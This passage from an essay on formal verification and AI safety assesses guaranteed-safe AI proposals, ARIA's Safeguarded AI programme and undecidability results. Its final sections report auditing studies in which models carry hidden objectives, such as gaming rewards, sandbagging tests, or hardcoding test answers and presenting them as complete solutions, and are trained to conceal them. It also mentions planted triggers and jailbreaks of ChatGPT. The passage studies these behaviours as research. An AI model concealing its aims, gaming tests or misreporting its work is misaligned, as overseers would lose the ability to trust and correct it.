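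Defenders reply that nobody needs such a simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. Omohundro would have the machine refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a body that has judged the sequence safe. Both are properties of the machine's software and locks, so a proof is plausible. But the proof would show only that the machine obeys the list or the signature. A committee of biologists would still judge what is harmful, and the machine would make a new virus if the committee wrongly approved it.

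Dickson's objection applies to one of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. The system's world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". So it isn't quite fair to call Dickson's version a straw man, as some defenders have, though the objection doesn't apply to the machine with a list.

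His next premise is that even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. Researchers at Google took several years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics. They propose inferring those facts from data and allowing for the remaining uncertainty.

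A proof can allow for uncertainty about how slippery the road is by assuming the worst case, but the resulting system may be impractical. If the model must always allow for ice, on which the brakes might slow the car at only 1 m/s², the required gap grows from 18.3 metres to 185 metres, and hardly anyone would buy the car even though it would be safe. The range of possibilities for a living body is so wide that a verifier that assumed the worst might reject every new drug.

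### Defining harm

Dickson also doubts that anyone can specify harm. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it with a false caption, so a specification against misinformation can't just require a chatbot's statements to be true. The developer can't know whether a user will keep an answer private or put it in a political speech. Allowing for every possible behaviour worked for the driver in front, but it fails here because almost any answer could do harm depending on who reads it, so the verifier would have to block nearly everything.

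Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague, and that a simpler measure can stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. They recommend narrower specifications for particular uses, or several specifications at once. They also argue that other approaches to AI safety face the same difficulty, because developers always have to say what a system should optimise for. This is true, but other approaches don't promise a guarantee, so a rough definition is less of a problem for them.

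They reply similarly to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model merely makes those beliefs explicit. I find this a persuasive reason to write the assumptions down, but not to expect them to be good.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans would show that accurate world models are possible. But a verifier needs a model that covers every plan, not just one good enough for the single plan an attacker uses.

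### Designing systems that people can verify

Omohundro's broader reply is that engineers should design systems so that a proof is possible, rather than try to verify whatever system they have. For example, no method can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but an engineer can add a time limit. Suppose a controller has to run a search, and nobody can predict how long the search will take. If the controller stops the search after one second and switches to a safe fallback, it provably responds on time.

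This also weakens some theoretical objections. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental barriers, partly because even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, but designers who can choose their cases may be able to avoid the hard ones.

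They can't redesign the human body or the electorate, however. Omohundro's example of a bridge shows another limit. Engineers could write their design rules in Lean and have software prove that a new bridge follows them. But people wrote those rules for engineers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall might find a design that follows every rule and still collapses, and a capable AI system could search for one.

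People also need to know whether the machine they are using is the one described in the proof. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily rule out a hidden circuit, and that a chatbot's user can't inspect the computer at the other end. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. That would help, but people would still need to inspect the factory that makes the hardware.

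### Where ARIA's programme stands

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Dalrymple was its first director. His successor, Ammann, rewrote the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. The rewritten thesis describes the original 2024 plan, which was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

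The plan has since changed a great deal. ARIA stopped a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme shortly before applications closed. In November 2025 it explained that it expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway (ARIA, 2025). The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its projects on physical systems and redirected the money mainly to cybersecurity. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

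By December 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. Earlier projects on physical systems continue to their planned end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. The whole programme finishes at the end of 2027.

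Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because the world model can be little more than a list of what an attacker can do. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter. The world model can still be wrong, even in cybersecurity. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same memory cells so often that neighbouring bits flip, which no theorem about the software alone would predict.

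ARIA abandoned the physical projects for reasons other than failure, so the change isn't evidence that Dickson was right. But his main objection was that he expected AI to help with proving much sooner than with modelling. The change leaves that unanswered, because the programme's first results will come mostly from the part where modelling is easiest.

### When people get what they wanted

Even if the world model is accurate and the specification records exactly what its authors wanted, step 5 can fail, because what they wanted may be bad for someone else.

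Suppose an electricity company serves ten districts of equal size and wants households to lose power for no more than one hour a year on average. Its AI controller cuts off the same district for ten hours every year and never cuts off the other nine. The average is one hour, so the verifier issues a certificate. The controller also passes validation, the check that a system meets the need behind it, because the company has what it asked for. The people in the tenth district, who didn't write the specification, have good reason to object.

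Self-driving cars raise the same issue. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification be a "rulebook", in which some rules take priority over others. If one manufacturer ranked the safety of passengers above that of pedestrians and a rival did the opposite, each could prove that its cars comply with its own rulebook, and a proof checker would accept both proofs.

A proof can help in such disputes by showing that a demand is impossible, which saves people from arguing about it. For example, if the electricity supply will fall short by ten district-hours a year, nobody can limit each of ten districts to 54 minutes of outages, because together they would absorb only nine hours. A verifier can also find cases in which two proposed specifications give different results, so that people can see what they are choosing between. Once they have agreed on a rule, a certificate lets them confirm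 that a system follows it without trusting whoever built it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries sign partly because they can check on each other.

But no proof can show that sharing the cuts equally is fairer than sparing the district with the hospital unless its premises already include a judgement about fairness. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should ideally come from collective deliberation, and that a written one makes public oversight easier because outsiders can read and challenge it. This is an advantage over values that training has left in a network's weights, but it depends on the company publishing the specification and on someone translating it for people who don't read formal logic.

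Deliberation won't always protect the people who lose out, either. If the ten districts voted purely in their own interest, nine would vote to keep cutting off the tenth. Ammann lists combining conflicting preferences among the programme's open challenges, and ARIA has funded six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to work on this and related questions. She wants specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Those publics may include children and people in other countries, who have no vote on what a company or government specifies.

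## Whether a proof is necessary

A proof that isn't sufficient could still be necessary, just as a driving licence doesn't make anyone a good driver but the law requires one. People who call a proof necessary may mean any of these claims:

- a desirable model must be correct, so it never gives a wrong answer;
- someone must have proved it correct;
- people must hold a proof before they can be confident in it.

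### Being correct, having a proof, and being confident

Suppose a coding assistant gets one request in fifty wrong, and its user catches nearly all the mistakes by running tests and reading the changes. The assistant can still be safe and good at its task, which is all that "desirable" requires here. The kind of mistake matters more than how often it happens. An assistant is still useful if it writes a clumsy function once in fifty requests, but not if it deletes a customer database that often. A desirable model may therefore have to be always correct about a few things, such as never deleting data without permission, and only good at the rest.

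A program can be correct without anyone having proved it. Programmers used a form of quicksort in Java's standard library for years before researchers verified it. The researchers found that the code had already been correct, although a comment in it stated a condition that didn't always hold. A model could likewise behave well for reasons that nobody has formalised.

The other method, TimSort, had a bug. TimSort looks for stretches of the list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. A rule about the lengths of the runs was supposed to keep the number waiting to be merged small. When de Gouw and de Boer tried to prove that the program maintained this rule, they found that it didn't, because it checked only the three most recent runs. They built a list that broke the rule and crashed the program, then extended the check to four runs and verified the repaired version.

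Before these investigations, programmers had much the same good reasons to trust both methods, even though one was faulty: experts had written them, and many people had used them without trouble. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program proofs, came to a similar view of software in general. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996), he attributed its reliability to design reviews, well-chosen tests and the steady removal of errors from products already in use, much as in other kinds of engineering. People can therefore be fairly confident without a proof, though how confident they need to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

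A model may also lack a proof because it behaved well and refused the task. Suppose someone asks for a program that encrypts every file on a hospital's network, with a proof that the right key will restore them all. The theorem would closely resemble lean-zip's, and an extortionist might want it to convince victims that paying would get their files back. A desirable model would usually decline, and a benchmark that included this task would count the refusal as a failure. If, to use invented figures, desirable models complied 5% of the time and undesirable ones 70%, an accepted proof would lower the probability that the model is desirable from 0.90 to about 0.39.

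### What a missing proof shows

When a model fails to prove a program correct, the program may be wrong, the specification may be wrong, or the prover may be too weak. In the experiment by Amrollahi and colleagues, 113 programs passed their tests but went unproved, most of them probably because the prover was too weak.

How much a failed attempt reveals depends on the strength of the prover. Suppose a program has a 90% chance of being right, its specification is sound, and the prover never accepts a false statement. If the prover can find proofs for 20% of right programs, a failure lowers the chance that this one is right to

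(0.90 × 0.80) / (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 0.88.

If it can find proofs for 99% of right programs, a failure lowers the chance to

(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 0.08.

In 2025, when models could prove programs correct for only a small share of even simple tasks, a missing proof was very weak evidence that a program was wrong. As models come close to proving everything true about small programs, a missing proof becomes a good reason to look for a bug or a faulty specification. For large programs and network weights, it still mainly reflects how weak the provers are. Even when a strong prover fails, showing that a program is wrong takes a counterexample, such as the list that crashed TimSort.

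Some true statements can't be proved within a given formal system. For example, a program could work through every possible proof in standard set theory, one after another, and delete the user's files if it ever reaches a contradiction. If set theory is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, the program will never delete anything. But a proof within set theory that the program is harmless would also prove that set theory is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

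In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes that any formal system rich enough to describe a general AI leaves some true facts about the AI's safety unprovable. This follows from Gödel's work, but it doesn't show that the facts people care about are unprovable. The file-deleting program's safety is unprovable because someone designed the program that way, and engineers who want a proof can avoid such designs.

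### Rice's theorem

Another limit applies to programs that judge other programs. In his doctoral thesis of 1951, Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program it might receive, whether that program has a given property, provided that

- the property depends only on what the program computes, and
- some programs have the property while others lack it.

"Returns the largest number in a list" is a property of this kind, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because it depends on the program's text. A machine can check it by counting the lines.

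The proof builds on a result by Alan Turing, who showed in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program a and input i, whether a eventually stops when run on i. Suppose someone had a perfect judge of list programs, which could always tell whether a program returns the largest number. Given any a and i, they could write a new program t:

```
t(xs):
    run a on i, and ignore the result
    return the largest number in xs
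```

If a stops on i, t goes on to return the largest number, and the judge approves it. If a runs forever, t never returns anything, and the judge rejects it. The judge's verdict on t would therefore reveal whether a stops on i. Since no program can work that out in every case, no perfect judge can exist. The same argument works for the property "never does harm" if the last line of t is changed to do something harmful, because t is then harmless only if a never stops.

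*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI. It assumes that people have already written a function that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Even then, no verifier can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs would be acceptable. For example, a model could contain a copy of the verifier and run it on the model's own code. It could then produce an unacceptable output if the verdict is "acceptable" and only acceptable outputs if the verdict is "unacceptable", so the verdict would be wrong either way.

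The theorem is about a method that works for every program, so it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. The induction about the largest number in a list is such a proof. People can also require whoever supplies a program to supply a proof, as Necula did, because a machine can always finish checking a proof that someone else has found. They will turn away some good programs that come without proofs, but the theorem only rules out a method that never makes this kind of mistake.

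Melo and colleagues are fairly hopeful, concluding that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems. They point out that an ordinary neural network with fixed-length inputs always finishes its calculation. In principle, someone could settle any question about its outputs by trying every input. But even with inputs of only 100 characters, at eight bits each, there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰, which is too many for anyone to try.

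Their more practical proposal is to run the judging function on each output and replace any it rejects with a stock reply that it accepts. People can prove that this system never gives an answer the function rejects, whatever the network does. But the proof would also cover a system that always gave the stock reply, and people would still have to write the judging function, so the problem of matching a specification to intent remains.

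Some researchers disagree about how far Rice's theorem applies to AI. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) used it to argue that nobody can decide in general whether a superintelligent machine would stay contained. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, develops a different formalism and argues that the theorem can't in general be used to settle whether traits such as being contained or moral are decidable. If Fox is right, the general problem may be solvable, but proofs about particular systems are possible either way.

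Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could in principle verify a fixed, finite system, but objects that a general AI that rewrites its own code won't stay fixed. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite, so he concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But his argument is essentially Rice's theorem applied to rewrites, and the same workaround applies. The system could adopt only those rewrites that come with a proof of safety. It would have to forgo some safe improvements that nobody could prove safe. He counts such restrictions as a sacrifice, but it may well be worth making for a system that could do great damage.

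### The theorem on safe, trusted general intelligence

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a result that sounds more alarming: an AI system that is safe and trusted can't be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define these terms as follows.

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
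- People trust a system if they assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs always stop. A itself always gives an answer, and always the same one to the same question. Now consider this program, called G:

```
G:
    ask A whether G always stops
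    if A answers "yes", loop for ever
    otherwise, stop
```

If A answered "yes", G would loop forever and the answer would be false, so a safe system never answers "yes". But then G stops, so "yes" would have been the right answer. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can follow this argument and has a short proof that G stops, while A can't answer "yes". A human can therefore provably solve a problem that A can't, so A is not an AGI.

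Trust matters to the proof because people unsure of A's safety couldn't conclude that G stops. Retraining A to recognise G wouldn't help for long, since someone could write a similar program about the retrained system. The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never finish, by having the program check a record of A's run instead of running A.

The result doesn't depend on programs that run forever. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a question about whether a program stops within T steps. The answer has a short proof, but a safe, trusted system has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. They also weaken the definition of safety for systems that always finish, so that the probability that the system answers "halts" only has to be within 0.25 of the program's true probability of halting, with a similar rule for "does not halt".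 Such a system still gives no answer about at least one program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

These definitions differ greatly from ordinary usage. A system that gave accurate instructions for making nerve gas would count as safe, because everything it claimed was true, but one that got a single date wrong would not. Trust is only an assumption, which could rest on a proof, years of testing or very little. The definition of AGI is so strict that one contrived question is enough to disqualify a system.

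People face similar questions. If Alice is asked, "Will your answer to this question be no?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong answers. If she stays silent, a bystander can correctly say that the answer is no, but nobody would conclude from this that the bystander is more intelligent than Alice. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that humans are superior in general, and they note that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

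The theorem bears on the claim that a desirable model must be correct, because no system can both answer every question that a human can settle and never be wrong. People shouldn't demand both, and a desirable model should be allowed to answer "don't know". But the theorem doesn't count against seeking proofs, because it applies equally to systems that people trust for other reasons.

### When to insist on a guarantee

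The best case for insisting on a proof is that people need to be very confident in a system when a great deal is at stake. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, as the makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices do. They don't think tests alone can show this, especially when people are looking for weaknesses. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a trigger for bad behaviour and make it cryptographically hard to find.

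They want at least level 8 on their scale of verification, which runs from 0 to 10. At level 8, testers can calculate how much of the space of possibilities they haven't yet covered. At level 9, the verifier establishes a sound upper limit on the probability of failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges as their historical example. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand bridges better. This is good evidence for demanding a theory and a stated failure rate, but weaker evidence for demanding a formal proof, because bridge builders didn't have one. They combined calculation with tests of materials, safety margins and lessons from earlier collapses. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such a combination, since they ask for a quantitative safety case based on tests, theory or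 both, but they expect that for very capable systems the theory will have to include a model of the world.

The ordinary methods in Hoare's account of reliable software include removing errors from products already in use, which works only if people find the errors and can recover from them. A crash in a sorting program meets both conditions. If a model helped someone release a deadly virus, people would find the error but couldn't undo it. They might not find an error in time if the model misbehaved only when nobody was checking. The case for a guarantee is therefore strongest where mistakes are irreversible or hard to detect. Such mistakes are more likely with very capable models, but a simple controller in a chemical plant can also make them.

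Demanding a guarantee that nobody can provide amounts to a ban. A ban may be right for a system that could cause a catastrophe, but it would be excessive for a translation tool. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend supporting research on tests that require few resources as well as on ambitious proofs, because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive. They also recommend several layers of protection. Some of these layers, such as a remote off switch, could have proofs even if the model they guard does not.

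Different kinds of fairly weak evidence can together make a strong case. Suppose a review of the training data, a long trial with real users and an inspection of the model's internals are each three times as likely to go well for a desirable model as for an undesirable one. If the results are independent once we know whether the model is desirable, three good results have a combined likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the probability of desirability from 0.90 to about 0.996. Independence is more plausible here than for a hundred proofs that all depend on one skill. It would still fail if, for example, a model that could hide its aims from users could also hide them from the people inspecting it.

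### Looking inside without a proof

Inspecting a model's internals is the main alternative to proof for learning about its methods and aims, because it might distinguish two models that give the same answers in every test.

Researchers test inspection methods with auditing games, in which one group plants a secret in a model and others try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two games from 2025. In one, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of gaming its rewards and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams that searched for the objective found it. In the other, investigators who could only send messages to the models and read their replies couldn't identify the ones that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

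Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because people can't search for a secret they already know. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore automated the search. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Some versions learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. All of them were then trained, either weakly or strongly, not to disclose it.

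The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each version, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that supplied varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
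| Conversation, plus a helper model that had the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that supplied the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't look inside the model. Tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions trained on documents with the weaker protection against confessing, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on versions with the stronger protection. No tool helped much on the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger protection. The average success rate there was 22.2%.

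Inspection did help in some cases. One version was sceptical of AI regulation but not of other kinds of regulation. The investigator discovered this in only one run out of 16 using conversation alone, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into features that people can often name. Some of these features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator knew what to ask about. But two of the tools that relied on varied prompts led to success in 15 runs.

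Another hidden behaviour resembles the specification gaming in Tan's experiment. Given an impossible programming problem, the model wrote the expected test answers into its program and presented it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator missed its significance and asked general questions about puzzles and code. People using such tools need to think of the right explanation as well as find the evidence for it.

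The evidence can also be false or misleading. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered a model's activity to make it more honest, its output often included confessions to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following them up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies in which a plausible explanation of a network's workings turned out to be incomplete or unrelated to what the network was doing.

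One safeguard is to check whether an explanation correctly predicts behaviour that researchers hadn't seen when they proposed it. For example, if they think a model always looks for the tests before it writes any code, they can predict what it will do when the tests are hidden, then hide them and check whether they were right. This check provides weaker evidence than a compact proof, but researchers can use it on models far too large for such a proof.

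A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training, because the narrow training used to plant it leaves recognisable traces. But a more capable investigator might make better use of the tools. The success rates are therefore only a rough guide to how well an audit would work on a real model.

The experiment's results do suggest how cautiously to treat an audit that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and an audit would find such a fault 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. With the 22.2% success rate for the hardest group, it lowers the chance only to about 8%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the investigator in the experiment always made ten guesses, and someone auditing a real model would have to work out which of them, if any, was true. An 8% risk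 might be acceptable for a fault like excessive flattery, but hardly for one that could kill people.
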